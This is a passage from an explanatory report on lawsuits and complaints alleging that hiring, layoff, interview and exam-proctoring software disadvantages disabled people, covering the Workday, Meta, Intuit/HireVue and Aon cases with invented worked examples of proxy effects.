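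To learn whether a particular employer's system disadvantages disabled people, an auditor would have to send matched applications through the whole system, with its real vacancies and cutoffs, and record who reached an interview. None of these studies did that. The applicants suing Workday allege discrimination by software already in use, and tests of GPT-4 or Llama cannot show whether that allegation is true.

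## Signs of illness in work data: the Workday and Meta lawsuits

Two lawsuits in northern California concern systems that companies already use. In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants allege that screening software rejects people partly because of signs of illness in their work histories. In the other, 26 Meta employees allege that the company used activity scores that fell while they were on leave to help choose them for dismissal. If the allegations are true, an employment gap or a low score served as a proxy for disability. Both companies deny the allegations, and no court has decided whether they are true.

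### Derek Mobley's applications

Workday sells software for managing staff and hiring. People who click on a vacancy on a site such as LinkedIn often arrive at a Workday page on the employer's website, where they create an account and upload a résumé. The applicants' case now centres on three features that Workday's customers can switch on. Candidate Skills Match estimates how well an applicant's skills fit the job, Spotlight measures how well an application matches the vacancy, and Fetch suggests past applicants to recruiters.

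Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in February 2023. *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), a ruling by the US District Court for the Northern District of California on whether his case could proceed, summarises his account. Since 2017 he had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday, and he was rejected every time. One job's requirements allegedly mirrored those of the contract work he was already doing for Hewlett Packard. Another company rejected him less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m.

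A rejection in the middle of the night suggests that no person read the application. It does not show which of the applicant's traits, if any, affected the result, or what kind of software rejected him, because an employer can set a simple rule that turns away anyone without a certain licence.

Mobley's résumé listed a 1995 degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college for men, which strongly suggests his race and age but not his depression. His disability claim relied on the Workday-branded assessments and personality tests that many employers had him take. He alleged that such tests are likely to reveal mental health disorders, and that people with depression and anxiety tend to do worse on them and be eliminated.

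### A software vendor as the employer's agent

Workday argued that the ADA and similar statutes did not apply to it because they cover employers and employment agencies, and it only sells software. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let the federal claims proceed. The statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer, and she reasoned that a company cannot escape liability by delegating a traditional task such as hiring. She found it plausible that customers had delegated decisions to reject or advance candidates to Workday. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), she rejected the claim that Workday was an employment agency because nothing supported the allegation that it recruited people.

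Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because Mobley had not alleged that Workday meant employers to use its tools in a discriminatory way. The judge allowed the disparate impact claims, which do not depend on intent, to proceed.

The ruling matters to applicants because they rarely know which employers use automated screening. Without the ruling, someone in Mobley's position might have to sue 100 companies separately. But a judge deciding a motion to dismiss must assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, and considers only whether they would amount to a violation. The employment lawyer Heather Bussing calls such a motion a legal "So what?" in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. Workday can still try to prove that its customers made every decision themselves, which would undermine the claim that it acted as their agent.

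### Jill Hughes's claim

Jill Hughes, a cancer survivor with asthma, joined the case later. On 6 March 2026, Lin dismissed Hughes's ADA claim because the complaint contained "no factual allegations" about how Workday's products discriminated against people with physical disabilities, HR Dive (2026) reported. Mobley's allegation about personality tests did not support her claim, because it did not explain how the software would disadvantage someone with asthma. Lin gave the plaintiffs until 27 March to amend the complaint.

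The plaintiffs filed a new explanation by the deadline. They alleged that hiring tools can pick up "proxy indicators" of illness, such as interruptions in employment, medical leave, and patterns consistent with treatment and recovery. They said the tools could then screen people out because of their inferred health, whatever their qualifications. Workday asked the judge to reject this part of the complaint, arguing that she had never permitted a new theory about proxies.

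Lin disagreed on 22 June. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, lawyers at Duane Morris, a firm that advises employers, report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that she considered the new allegations squarely within the changes she had allowed. Her order settled what the plaintiffs could put in their complaint. She did not find that Workday's tools use employment gaps or medical leave, or that any employer rejected Hughes because of them. HR Dive reported that, in Lin's view, the amended complaint strengthened Hughes's claim by connecting her rejections to such screening. The plaintiffs will still need evidence of that connection.

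Some of the listed indicators are more plausible than others. Someone who leaves a job for cancer treatment will usually have a gap on her résumé, but someone who takes three months of medical leave and returns to the same job will not, because she stayed employed. A screening tool could take that leave into account only if the applicant mentioned it or the tool had another source of information.

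### How a model could learn to penalise a gap

A model can learn to mark down gaps from recruiters' past decisions, even if nobody gives it any information about health. Suppose that a company's recruiters used to interview 20% of suitable applicants who had worked without a break, and 10% of equally skilled applicants with a gap of six months or more. The recruiters may have thought that people with gaps were out of practice. A developer trains a model on these decisions, using the formula

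ln(P / (1 − P)) = a + b·gap

where P is the probability of an interview and "gap" is 1 for an applicant with a gap and 0 for anyone else. The model fits the past decisions best when a is about −1.39 and b is about −0.81, so a gap cuts an applicant's odds of an interview by more than half.

Suppose that 1,000 equally skilled people apply. In this invented example, 100 of them have had a long illness, and 60 of those have a gap in their work history. Of the other 900, 90 have a gap for some other reason, such as caring for a child or studying. The model gives everyone with a gap the same lower score. If the employer sets a cutoff between the two scores, it rejects 60% of the people who have had a long illness and 10% of the others.

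| Applicants (invented figures) | Number | Rejected for a gap | Share who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had a long illness | 100 | 60 | 40% |
| Had no long illness | 900 | 90 | 90% |

The old recruiters were half as likely to interview people with gaps as people without them, but the cutoff rejects everyone with a gap. About 60% of the 150 people it rejects were never ill, so an employer who treated a gap as a sign of illness would usually be wrong. The cutoff still rejects most of the applicants who had been ill.

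Workday's denials do not fully answer an allegation of this kind. It told HR Dive that it does not train its AI tools for recruiters to use or recognise traits such as race, age or disability. The same would be true of the model in the example, which has no information about anyone's health. In June the company added that its technology looks only at job qualifications. This is a better answer if "qualifications" excludes employment dates, because a tool that compares a list of skills with a job posting might never detect a gap. But if the tool counts years of recent experience as a qualification, a gap could lower the applicant's score.

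### The ADA's screen-out rule

The ADA covers selection criteria that look neutral but harm disabled people. An employer may not use tests or other selection criteria that "screen out or tend to screen out an individual with a disability", or a class of such individuals, unless it can show that the criterion, as used, is job-related for the position and consistent with business necessity. An employer relying on this defence must also consider whether the person could meet the requirement with a reasonable accommodation.

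A hospital might lawfully require operating-theatre nurses to have practised within the past two years, if it can show that their skills fade and that a refresher course would not be enough. It would be much harder to justify penalising any employment gap in applicants for any job. The employer would need evidence that people with gaps do the job worse. Showing that the model accurately predicts whom recruiters used to interview would not justify the penalty, because a model that had learned the recruiters' prejudice would also predict this very well.

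The provision covers a criterion that screens out "an individual", so a plaintiff can in principle win by showing what a tool did to her, without statistics about disabled people as a group. This matters because an average over all disabled applicants can hide harm to people with one condition, as in the audit of GPT-4.

### The evidence the applicants need

Hughes would have to show that an employer had switched on one of the challenged features for a job she applied for, that the feature scored her, that signs of her illness lowered the score, and that she lost her chance of the job as a result. The most direct test would be to run her application through the same system twice, once with the gap in her employment and once without it, as in the résumé experiments. That would require the model as it was when she applied, with the employer's settings. Without it, her lawyers would need records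 of many applicants, including who was disabled and what score each received.

The plaintiffs have had trouble obtaining such evidence. They asked for data from Workday's bias tests, but Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused the request on 29 May 2026, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. She ruled that attorney-client privilege, which keeps legal advice confidential, protected the data. Workday had told the court that its lawyers selected the data, that it ran the tests to obtain legal advice, and that it had not given the data to a regulator. The plaintiffs replied that Workday had given up the privilege by advertising its bias testing in an "AI Fact Sheet". Beeler held that Workday did not give up the privilege by mentioning the tests' existence outside the litigation.

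Workday can therefore tell the press that it tests its products rigorously to confirm that they "do not harm protected groups", while the plaintiffs cannot examine the tests. The ruling is not evidence that the results were bad, because privilege can protect favourable results too. Without privilege, a company that feared disclosure might do less testing. But outsiders have no reason to give Workday's statement much weight. Maatman and colleagues advise other companies to have lawyers direct their bias testing, so results that could settle similar disputes may become harder to obtain from those companies too.

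Beeler also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, because Workday had no legal right to demand the data from them. Some customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday for the data, and she encouraged the parties to resolve the matter between themselves. She did order Workday to produce the workforce reports it files with the government, since it uses the same tools in its own hiring. The standard report, known as EEO-1, counts employees by race and sex but not by disability.

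### The dispute over a class action

The applicants now want to sue on behalf of nationwide classes of people who allege discrimination by race, sex, age or disability. A judge will allow a class action only if the members' claims share important questions that a court can answer for all of them. Workday filed its opposition on 10 November 2026. *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of the filing, quotes the company calling itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and links to a copy of the filing hosted by Reuters.

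Workday argues that the proposed classes would cover millions of applicants to hundreds of employers over six years. More than 11,500 organisations use its software, and each decides which features to turn on and how to configure them. Two companies built the three challenged features and trained them on different data. Workday adds that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court would have to determine job by job whether Workday acted as an agent. It also says the plaintiffs' expert declined to give an opinion on causation.

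One of Workday's figures shows a weakness in the plaintiffs' case. In sworn statements, applicants described rejection or silence from 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. Fewer than one in five of these employers could have used such a feature, so a rejection sent through Workday's platform is poor evidence that its AI scored the applicant. The figure is much weaker evidence that the features are harmless, because the people who joined the suit are mostly those whom employers rejected. Their statements cannot show whether employers using the features reject disabled applicants more often than other employers do.

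A disability class action faces an added difficulty because it needs evidence that its members share. An applicant with depression who says that a personality test harmed her needs different evidence from Hughes, who relies on signs of medical treatment. The screen-out rule is more helpful to individuals, who can each describe their own case.

In a second filing, Workday asked the judge to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age discrimination claim. It says that for most of them there is no evidence that its AI scored, sorted or ranked them. The group's claim concerns only age, but a disability class would face the same objection. Lin is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) also gives March 2027 for the class-action hearing.

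### Activity scores at Meta

In the Workday case, illness would show up in an applicant's employment dates, while the employees suing Meta say it showed up as missing activity. Meta announced in April 2026 that it would cut about 8,000 jobs, a tenth of its workforce. Twenty-six of the employees it had selected sued anonymously in federal court in Oakland on 13 July, while they were still employed. Their departures were due to begin on 22 July.

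*Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims* (Sellers, 2026) lists the systems that the plaintiffs say Meta used to score and rank them. They allege that one was a productivity score based on keystrokes, mouse activity, screen content, browser history and messages. Others included AI-assisted performance-review tools and dashboards that counted each person's use of AI in tokens, the units of text that a language model processes. The plaintiffs also named Metamate, an internal chatbot, and "second brain" agents trained on employees' own messages and documents.

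Someone on medical leave produces no keystrokes and uses no tokens. The plaintiffs allege that Meta neither paused the systems for people on approved leave nor reviewed their cases individually, so their scores fell and they were more likely to lose their jobs. Recording lawful absence as poor work is a misreading in the sense used earlier, and the low score then acts as a proxy when it influences who keeps their job.

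Not all of the alleged harm concerns disability. *26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers* (Ortutay and Olson, 2026) reports that about half the plaintiffs had taken leave for pregnancy, a new child or caring for a relative, though all 26 had asked for or received an accommodation for a disability. One man with a serious health condition says his manager warned him that he would be selected for the layoffs if he took leave. If true, this is evidence of a person's intention, and his claim may not depend on how any software worked.

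### A worked example: 18 weeks out of 26

This example uses invented figures, which do not describe Meta's systems, to calculate the effect of ignoring leave. Ana, Ben and Cara work for the same company, which measures their activity in points over 26 weeks. Ana and Cara each earn 10 points per week worked, and Ben earns 8. Cara takes eight weeks of medical leave, so she works for 18 weeks.

| Employee (invented) | Weeks worked | Points per week worked | Total points | Score without adjustment (total ÷ 26) | Score adjusted for leave (total ÷ weeks worked) |
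|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 26 | 10 | 260 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Ben | 26 | 8 | 208 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Cara | 18 | 10 | 180 | 6.9 | 10.0 |

Without an adjustment, Cara has the lowest score, although she works as fast as Ana and faster than Ben, so she loses her job if the company dismisses the lowest scorer. To match Ana's total, she would have to earn 14.4 points a week, 44% more than Ana does. Dividing each total by the weeks worked gives Cara and Ana the same score and puts Ben last.

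*When Neutral AI Metrics Aren't*, a commentary by the law firm Holland & Hart, describes the plaintiffs' theory in much the same terms. One plaintiff alleges that her score for adopting AI fell after her leave because the system counted her time away as a gap instead of excluding it from the measurement period.

Adjusting for leave does not remove every effect of illness. If Cara works at half speed for four of her 18 weeks, before and after treatment, she earns 160 points and an adjusted score of 8.9. Once an employer has provided any accommodation a disabled employee is due, it may generally hold her to the same output standard as others. The law therefore gives Cara less protection for the slow weeks than for the weeks she missed.

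Guidance on accommodation issued in 2002 by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the ADA at work, directly supports the claim about the missing weeks. It describes a salesperson who took five months of leave as an accommodation. Her employer compared everyone's sales over a year and dismissed her because hers were too low. The commission considered this retaliation and a denial of accommodation, because the employer had not taken into account that she worked only part of the year.

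### Meta's reply and the state of the case

Meta says that people, not AI, chose whom to lay off. Linh Doan, a director in its human resources department, said in a sworn declaration that business leaders used documented, neutral criteria: job level, past performance ratings, tenure, location, job function, specialised skills and the efficiency of reporting lines. According to Doan, no one selected a plaintiff because of leave or disability. Meta has also denied that employees' use of AI was a factor in choosing people for dismissal or in performance reviews.

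If this account is accurate, it defeats the claim that software chose the plaintiffs, but it does not explain how Meta arrived at the performance ratings. A manager who relies on a rating that was never adjusted for leave repeats the error in the example above, even without using software. The plaintiffs would need to show that their ratings fell because of their absence and that the ratings influenced their selection.

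On 17 July, Judge William Orrick refused to issue an emergency order halting the departures. He found that the plaintiffs had raised "serious questions going to the merits" but had not shown that they were likely to win. According to Wiessner's Reuters analysis, *Meta employees' lawsuit shows that if AI fires you ...*, Orrick wrote that the workers "were not in the rooms where it happened" and that he had to take Meta at its word because they had no evidence to rebut the company. The workers' lawyers responded by asking current and former Meta employees to come forward.

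Orrick also held that money could later make up for lost pay, shares and health insurance, so those losses did not justify an emergency order. The plaintiffs' lawyers had argued that losing insurance during medical treatment was irreversible. Orrick was more concerned about four plaintiffs who needed visas sponsored by Meta to stay in the United States, and he ordered the company to explain how it had selected them.

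At a hearing on 24 August, the latest reported step in the case, Orrick said that the workers would probably not get a longer-lasting order either. The evidence so far had not persuaded him that they were likely to win, and he thought that arbitration, where they can request an independent audit of the layoffs, probably suited their claims better (Miller, 2026, *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration*).

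The Meta workers had signed agreements to use arbitration, a confidential process that replaces a trial. The agreements bar class actions and jury trials, and let the workers ask a court only for temporary relief. If an arbitrator finds that Meta's scores penalised illness, other employees may never learn of it. Workday has no such agreements with people who apply for jobs with its customers, so its case has remained in open court.

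### Whether the federal retreat reaches the ADA

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact liability. Ortutay and Olson report that the order led the EEOC to drop some workers' cases. The commission had never sued an employer over AI on its own initiative before the order, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), but it had filed a brief supporting Mobley.

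The order is worded broadly enough to include the ADA, but it could not change the act, because only Congress can repeal the screen-out rule. In *Raytheon v. Hernandez* (2003), the Supreme Court recognised that plaintiffs can bring disparate impact claims under the ADA, and private plaintiffs still can. Gerald Maatman, one of the Duane Morris lawyers, told CXM (2026) that disparate impact is "alive and well" in private suits such as Mobley's. Lin allowed Hughes's claim to proceed more than a year after the president signed the order.

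The effect on the EEOC's own ADA work is less clear. Ortutay and Olson describe the retreat mainly in terms of race and gender, and do not report how the commission now handles complaints that a selection tool screens out disabled people. The commission could still pursue some of these cases without relying on disparate impact. Punishing someone for taking leave as an accommodation, as in the salesperson example, can be retaliation, and refusing to adjust a test may be a failure to accommodate the applicant.

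Workers who have signed arbitration agreements have the most to lose if the commission does not sue, because few other routes could bring a dispute like the one at Meta to a public trial. In *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002), an ADA case, the Supreme Court held that an employee's arbitration agreement does not stop the commission from suing the employer in court.

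## Video interviews and personality tests in hiring

In 2024, Intuit, the maker of the tax software TurboTax, turned down a Deaf woman for promotion. Legal papers identify her only as D.K. Unlike the applicants suing Workday, who know little about why employers rejected them, she received written advice, which included a suggestion that she "practice active listening". HireVue's platform had recorded her interview. On 19 March 2025, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and three other legal groups filed a complaint on her behalf against Intuit and HireVue with the Colorado Civil Rights Division and the EEOC, according to Public Justice (2025), one of the groups.

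### D.K.'s interview at Intuit

The ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025) gives D.K.'s account. She is Pawnee, speaks English with a deaf accent and uses American Sign Language. She had worked for Intuit over five tax seasons, and her manager encouraged her to apply for a promotion. In June 2024, Intuit asked her to complete a HireVue interview, in which applicants listen to recorded questions and film their answers. She had already told the chair of Intuit's accessibility team that HireVue might exclude disabled applicants.

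HireVue did not subtitle everything the recorded interviewer said, so D.K. asked for captions typed live by a trained person. She did not ask for a sign-language interpreter because the ones Intuit had provided before could not handle complex tax terms. Intuit replied that she could turn on subtitles in HireVue, but she found no such option when she started. She had to rely on Chrome's automatic captions, which made more mistakes when the interviewer used complicated words.

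Intuit rejected her on 13 August. Six weeks later, she received the email about active listening, which also recommended "more concise and direct answers" and greater confidence. She believed that HireVue's software had written it, because of its return address and generic language. The generic language also makes the email weaker evidence of how her interview was scored, since it may be stock advice. In an account published by the ACLU of Oklahoma, she called the comment about listening "deeply offensive".

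The ACLU argues that the poor captions made it harder for D.K. to know what the interviewer was asking, and that HireVue's software probably transcribed her answers badly and then scored the faulty transcript. If so, the software marked down her ordinary speech without detecting that she was deaf. The ACLU bases the second claim on research on similar software and does not cite a transcript or score from her interview.

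Earlier, Intuit had used software to measure how closely staff followed scripts on customer calls, and D.K. scored low. After a meeting with her manager, she learned that the software was misrecognising her words and reporting departures from the script that she had not made. Intuit moved her from phone calls to written chat instead of correcting the measure.

### The companies' denials

Both companies say the complaint is "entirely without merit". HireVue's chief executive, Jeremy Friedman, told HR Dive that Intuit "did not use a HireVue AI-based assessment". Intuit said it provides reasonable accommodations to all candidates.

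If Friedman is right, the allegation that HireVue's software scored D.K. fails. The allegation about captions would remain, because an employer's duty to accommodate an applicant does not depend on whether a person or software evaluates her answers.

Errors in automatic transcription can also harm speakers when people judge them. In *Lost in Transcription* (Kadoma, Shrivastava and Naaman, 2026), 207 online workers in the United States watched talks with either accurate or faulty subtitles, given by speakers with various accents. Faulty subtitles lowered viewers' ratings of both the speaker and the content, whatever the accent. A recruiter watching a badly subtitled interview might react the same way, although the experiment did not test deaf speech or hiring.

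Fisher Phillips' *AI Screening Systems Face Fresh Scrutiny* explains that the agencies first investigate and may try to arrange a settlement if they find evidence of discrimination. D.K. can also ask for a letter that gives her 90 days to sue. Bussing's *What's Up with AI and HR Tech Litigation?* reported in spring 2026 that the case was still before an agency, where outsiders can see little of the process. Bussing expected it to settle. Neither agency has announced a finding.

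### From a deaf accent to a low score

Speech recognition software converts a recording into the words its model rates most probable. Most commercial systems are trained on fluent, non-disabled speech, according to *EvolveCaptions* (2025), which presents a captioning tool for deaf and hard-of-hearing people. They are therefore less accurate when a speaker's rhythm, articulation or intonation is unlike that in the training data.

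Researchers measure transcription errors with the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. Suppose an applicant says, "I would ask him privately why he was late", and the software writes, "I would ask him probably why he was eight". Two of the nine words are wrong, so the error rate is 22%, but the transcript no longer shows the tact or mentions the lateness that the question was about.

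In the process the ACLU describes, a second AI system interprets the transcript, and a third program scores the answer for job competencies. A scoring program trained on transcripts that people had rated would learn to give incoherent answers low marks. If it has only the text, it cannot distinguish an incoherent answer from a coherent one that the software transcribed badly.

A simplified calculation shows how errors can add up. Suppose that a good answer makes four points, and that the program recognises a point only if the transcript contains all three of its key words. If errors strike words independently, the expected scores are:

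| Word error rate | Chance that a point survives | Expected score out of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% | 3.4 |
| 31% | 33% | 1.3 |
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.5 |

Real scoring systems would probably lose less, because a language model can often guess the meaning of a damaged sentence.

The 50% row is close to an average that researchers have measured. *Quantification of Automatic Speech Recognition System Performance* (Zhao, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tested commercial systems on 850 recordings of deaf, hard-of-hearing and hearing speakers. According to the ACLU's summary, several systems did ten times worse on deaf and hard-of-hearing speech, getting every other word wrong on average.

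Deaf people's speech varies so much that an average error rate can be misleading. In *Deaf and Hard of Hearing Access to Intelligent Personal Assistants* (2026), Amazon's Alexa made no errors with half of the participants and recognised nothing said by two others. For the rest, the error rate ranged from 0.61% to 30.91%. Alexa handles a familiar range of commands, so open-ended interview answers may be harder to recognise. But these results mean that some deaf applicants might be at no disadvantage in an automated interview, while others could not pass however good their answers were.

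Newer speech recognition systems still have trouble with accents. *CARB* (2026), which tested systems on native and second-language speakers of English, found that errors increased with the strength of the accent, and that mispronunciation did not explain this. Giving the systems the context of an answer reduced errors overall, but made them more likely to replace what a speaker had said with the expected answer. In an interview, context could correct a badly transcribed answer or credit an applicant with something she never said. The study did not include deaf speakers, so it does not show how large either effect would be for them.

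### Kyle Behm and the Aon tests

A personality test can disadvantage disabled people even when it records every answer correctly, because a condition such as depression can affect the answers. Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016) describes the case of Kyle Behm, who had left Vanderbilt University for treatment of bipolar disorder and later applied for a part-time job at a Kroger supermarket. A friend told him that the personality test had "red-lighted" him. The questions reminded Behm of a test he had taken in hospital, which measured five broad traits, including neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and low mood).

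Behm and his father, a lawyer, concluded that such tests screened for mental illness and took complaints about seven companies to the EEOC. Lowe's, one of the seven, later changed its online application process. No court decided whether the tests were unlawful. Psychologists also use the five traits to study healthy people, so the resemblance Behm noticed is not strong evidence that Kroger was looking for illness. But people with depression tend to score higher on neuroticism, so an employer that rejects high scorers will reject people with depression more often, whatever its purpose.

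In May 2024, the ACLU made a similar argument about Aon, a consulting company that sells hiring tests. Its *In re Aon Consulting FTC Act complaint* (2024) asks the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, to investigate three products. The first, ADEPT-15, is a personality questionnaire that the ACLU says tests for close proxies of autism, depression and anxiety. Legal Dive reports that the second, a video interview tool, looks for remarks that match the same traits. The third, a game called gridChallenge, measures cognitive ability.

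The ACLU accuses Aon of deceptive marketing, so it does not have to show that an employer rejected an applicant because of a score. Aon says its assessments are fair and "have no adverse impact". The ACLU's *Model Cards for gridChallenge ADEPT 15 and vidAssess* (2024) notes that Aon's own study of gridChallenge found lower average scores for non-white test-takers. It adds that outsiders do not know whether Aon or its customers have checked the game's effect on disabled people. The evidence about race is therefore stronger than the evidence about disability, for which the ACLU relies mainly on the content of the questions.

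Dustin Jones, who has autism, depression and post-traumatic stress disorder, sued Aon and the sales company MarketStar on 3 December 2025. According to the *2025 Complaint against AON and MarketStar* (2025), he took the ADEPT-15 and gridChallenge tests in February 2023 while applying for a sales engineering job. He says such tests are likely to reveal mental health conditions and that MarketStar automatically rejects or downgrades low scorers. But he also says his interviews after the tests, with a recruiter, a director and two engineers, went well before the company stopped replying. MarketStar evidently did not reject him automatically, so he will need evidence that his scores influenced the people who later decided.

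### When a test is a medical examination

The ADA prohibits employers from requiring a medical examination or asking about disability before making a conditional job offer. Until then, they may ask only about an applicant's ability to do the job. After the offer, an employer may require a medical examination if everyone entering the same kind of job has to take one. This order helps applicants detect discrimination, because an employer that withdraws an offer right after an examination can't easily blame something else.

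This rule is broader in one way than the rule against criteria that screen out disabled people. An employer breaks it by giving the examination too early, even if the results harm nobody, and cannot defend itself by showing that the examination was related to the job. An applicant who wants compensation generally still has to show that the violation harmed her.

EEOC guidance from 1995 defines a medical examination as a test that seeks information about a person's health or impairments. A test is more likely to count as one if a health professional gives it or interprets the results, if its designers meant it to reveal an impairment, if people usually take it in a medical setting, or if it measures the body's responses instead of how well someone performs a task. An employer may therefore time an applicant completing a maze on a screen, but a game that analysed the same cursor movements for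 signs of Parkinson's disease would probably be a medical examination.

A questionnaire can also count as a medical examination. In *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center* (2005), the company had given employees seeking promotion the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, which clinicians use in diagnosing mental illness. The company argued that it was measuring only work-related traits, and no psychologist interpreted the answers. A federal appeals court still held that the test was a medical examination because it was designed, at least in part, to reveal mental illness.

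Most hiring questionnaires are less clinical. In 2022, the EEOC gave the example of a test that asks whether friends would describe the applicant as generally optimistic. It did not consider this a question about disability, even though answering no might be related to a mental health condition. But if an applicant with major depression answered no and lost the job as a result, the test might unlawfully screen her out. Jones claims that Aon's tests both ask about disability and unlawfully screen out disabled applicants. A lawyer quoted by Law360 warned that employers using personality assessments face a high risk of liability on both grounds.

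The ACLU is now challenging Emotify, a Criteria Corporation product that asks applicants to match facial expressions to descriptions of emotions. Criteria sells it as a measure of emotional intelligence. In a complaint to California's Civil Rights Department on 6 October 2026, the ACLU (2026) argued that Emotify closely resembles clinical tests for autism and is likely to reveal a disability, so it probably counts as a medical examination. *Karraker* concerned an actual clinical test, so the ACLU has to persuade the department that a close resemblance is enough.

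### When an adjustment makes a test fair

An employer can make some tests fair with a simple adjustment. If a game measures reaction time by telling players to click on red dots and ignore green ones, a colour-blind player may lose points because they can't tell the dots apart. Changing the colours solves the problem.

Changing the game's colours does not affect the skill it measures. Emotify, however, measures the ability to read faces, so no similar change would make it fair to an autistic applicant who has trouble reading them. The employer would have to drop the test or show that the job requires the skill. A trained person could have typed the captions for D.K., and her complaint is that Intuit did not provide this adjustment.

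### The EEOC's 2022 guidance and its withdrawal

In May 2022, the EEOC published guidance on how the ADA applies to hiring software, including video interviews. In one example, software that scores speech patterns gives a low mark to an applicant with a speech impediment. The EEOC said employers could be responsible for the tests they use even if another company designed or ran them. It also warned employers not to rely on a vendor's assurance that a tool was free of bias, because checks for racial or sex bias do not show how the tool treats people with different disabilities.

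The commission asked employers to tell applicants what a tool measures, how it does so, and how to request an accommodation. It said staff should learn to recognise these requests and offer another assessment when a tool would put a disabled person at a disadvantage. It also said employers should measure only abilities the job requires, and measure them directly instead of through traits that tend to go with them. Under this advice, Intuit would have had reason to arrange another form of interview for D.K., and MarketStar would have had to consider why a sales engineer needed a particular personality.

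The guidance did not have the force of law. HR Dive reported in March 2025 that the EEOC had rescinded its documents on AI and workplace discrimination after President Trump issued orders reversing his predecessor's AI policy. The ADA did not change, so the ban on early medical examinations and the duty to accommodate applicants still apply. But the rescinded documents had explained plainly to employers how those duties apply to software, and applicants could cite them when asking for an alternative.

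Jones had filed his charge with the EEOC in November 2023, while the guidance was still in force. The commission dismissed the charge and told him he had 90 days to sue. If he met that deadline, he received the notice in September 2025 or later, around the time the commission was closing its disparate impact cases. His court complaint does not give the reason for the dismissal.

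## Exam and essay software that takes disability for cheating

Colleges use two kinds of anti-cheating software that can mistake signs of disability for cheating. Proctoring software, which supervises exams that students take at home, flags certain movements, sounds and keystrokes as suspicious. AI-writing detectors estimate from an essay's style whether a language model wrote it. A student who disputes the result may have to disclose her disability.

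### From webcam to suspicion score

Remote proctoring spread quickly when the COVID-19 pandemic closed exam halls. Kwapisz, Ackerman and colleagues (2025), in *Surveillance and Disability in Online Proctored Exams*, describe three forms: a person watches the student live, someone reviews a recording afterwards, or software flags suspicious events for a person to check.

An automated exam usually begins with an identity check, in which the student holds a card up to the webcam and software compares her face with a photograph. During the exam, the software tracks her face, eyes and movements, listens for sounds, and logs her keystrokes and open programs. It records a flag when something looks irregular. Many disabled students do these things for reasons unrelated to cheating:

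| Signal | What can raise a flag | Possible disability-related cause |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The face or card does not match | Facial surgery, or a blind student who cannot line up the card |
| Presence | The student leaves the frame | A bathroom break, taking medication, leaning in to read |
| Gaze | The eyes leave the screen | Involuntary eye movements |
| Movement | Fidgeting or repeated motion | Tics, or stimming (repeated movements common among autistic people) |
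| Sound | Speech | Reading aloud, dictation, vocal tics |
| Computer activity | Another program is running | A screen reader or magnifier |

Brown and colleagues describe many of these conflicts and add that the US government does not examine bias against disabled people when it tests face recognition. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Honorlock*, a page on the limits of one proctoring product, warns that some disabled students cannot hold an ID card in view of the webcam.

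A product may then combine the flags into a suspicion score. One simple method measures how far a student is from the class average:

score = (x − m) / s

Here x is the number of times the student looked away, m is the class average and s is the standard deviation, a measure of how much students vary. Suppose students look away 20 times an hour on average, with a standard deviation of 8. A student whose eye condition makes her look away 60 times scores 5, while a cheating student who looks away 24 times, including glances at a hidden phone, scores 0.5. The score measures how far a student is from the class average, so it is a poor guide to cheating when a disability causes the difference.

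Extra time, a common accommodation, can make this worse. A student with 50% more time who triggers flags at the same rate as everyone else will get 50% more flags, so she is more likely to reach any fixed limit.

### Explaining oneself to a stranger

Kwapisz and colleagues interviewed 16 students who had official exam accommodations. One leaned towards the screen and clicked on a magnifier to see better, and her exam ended midway because she had reached the limit on flags. She explained the reason to the live proctor, who said they were only following procedure. When she retook the exam, a more lenient proctor flagged her less often.

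Another student sometimes leaves the room for pain relievers. On returning, the student shows them to the camera, tells the proctor to consult the accessibility office, and may also email the instructor. A third could not find any way to contact the proctor and finished an exam in a wet diaper. Courtney Bergan, who has low vision and post-traumatic stress disorder, told Brown and colleagues that a ProctorU proctor refused her the bathroom and medication breaks already approved for her law school admission test. She rushed through the last section and fears that her uncontrolled eye movements will be flagged during the bar exam.

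Students who ask for an exemption also have to disclose their disability, though usually to an office that already has their records. One interviewee told a disability adviser that being watched made it hard to concentrate, and was able to opt out of video monitoring. Another had to request her accommodations again for every exam.

Smarter Services' *Myths About Remote Proctoring Accessibility* describes a partial remedy. The company's software shows the proctor and instructor a student's accommodation but not her disability. This protects a student whose note mentions only extra time, but a note that mentions a screen reader can still reveal her disability. The Inclusive Design Research Centre recommends that no appeal should depend on disclosing a disability. An instructor could sometimes follow this advice by asking the student to explain her answers, without asking why her eyes moved.

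### Evidence that proctoring software flags disabled students more often

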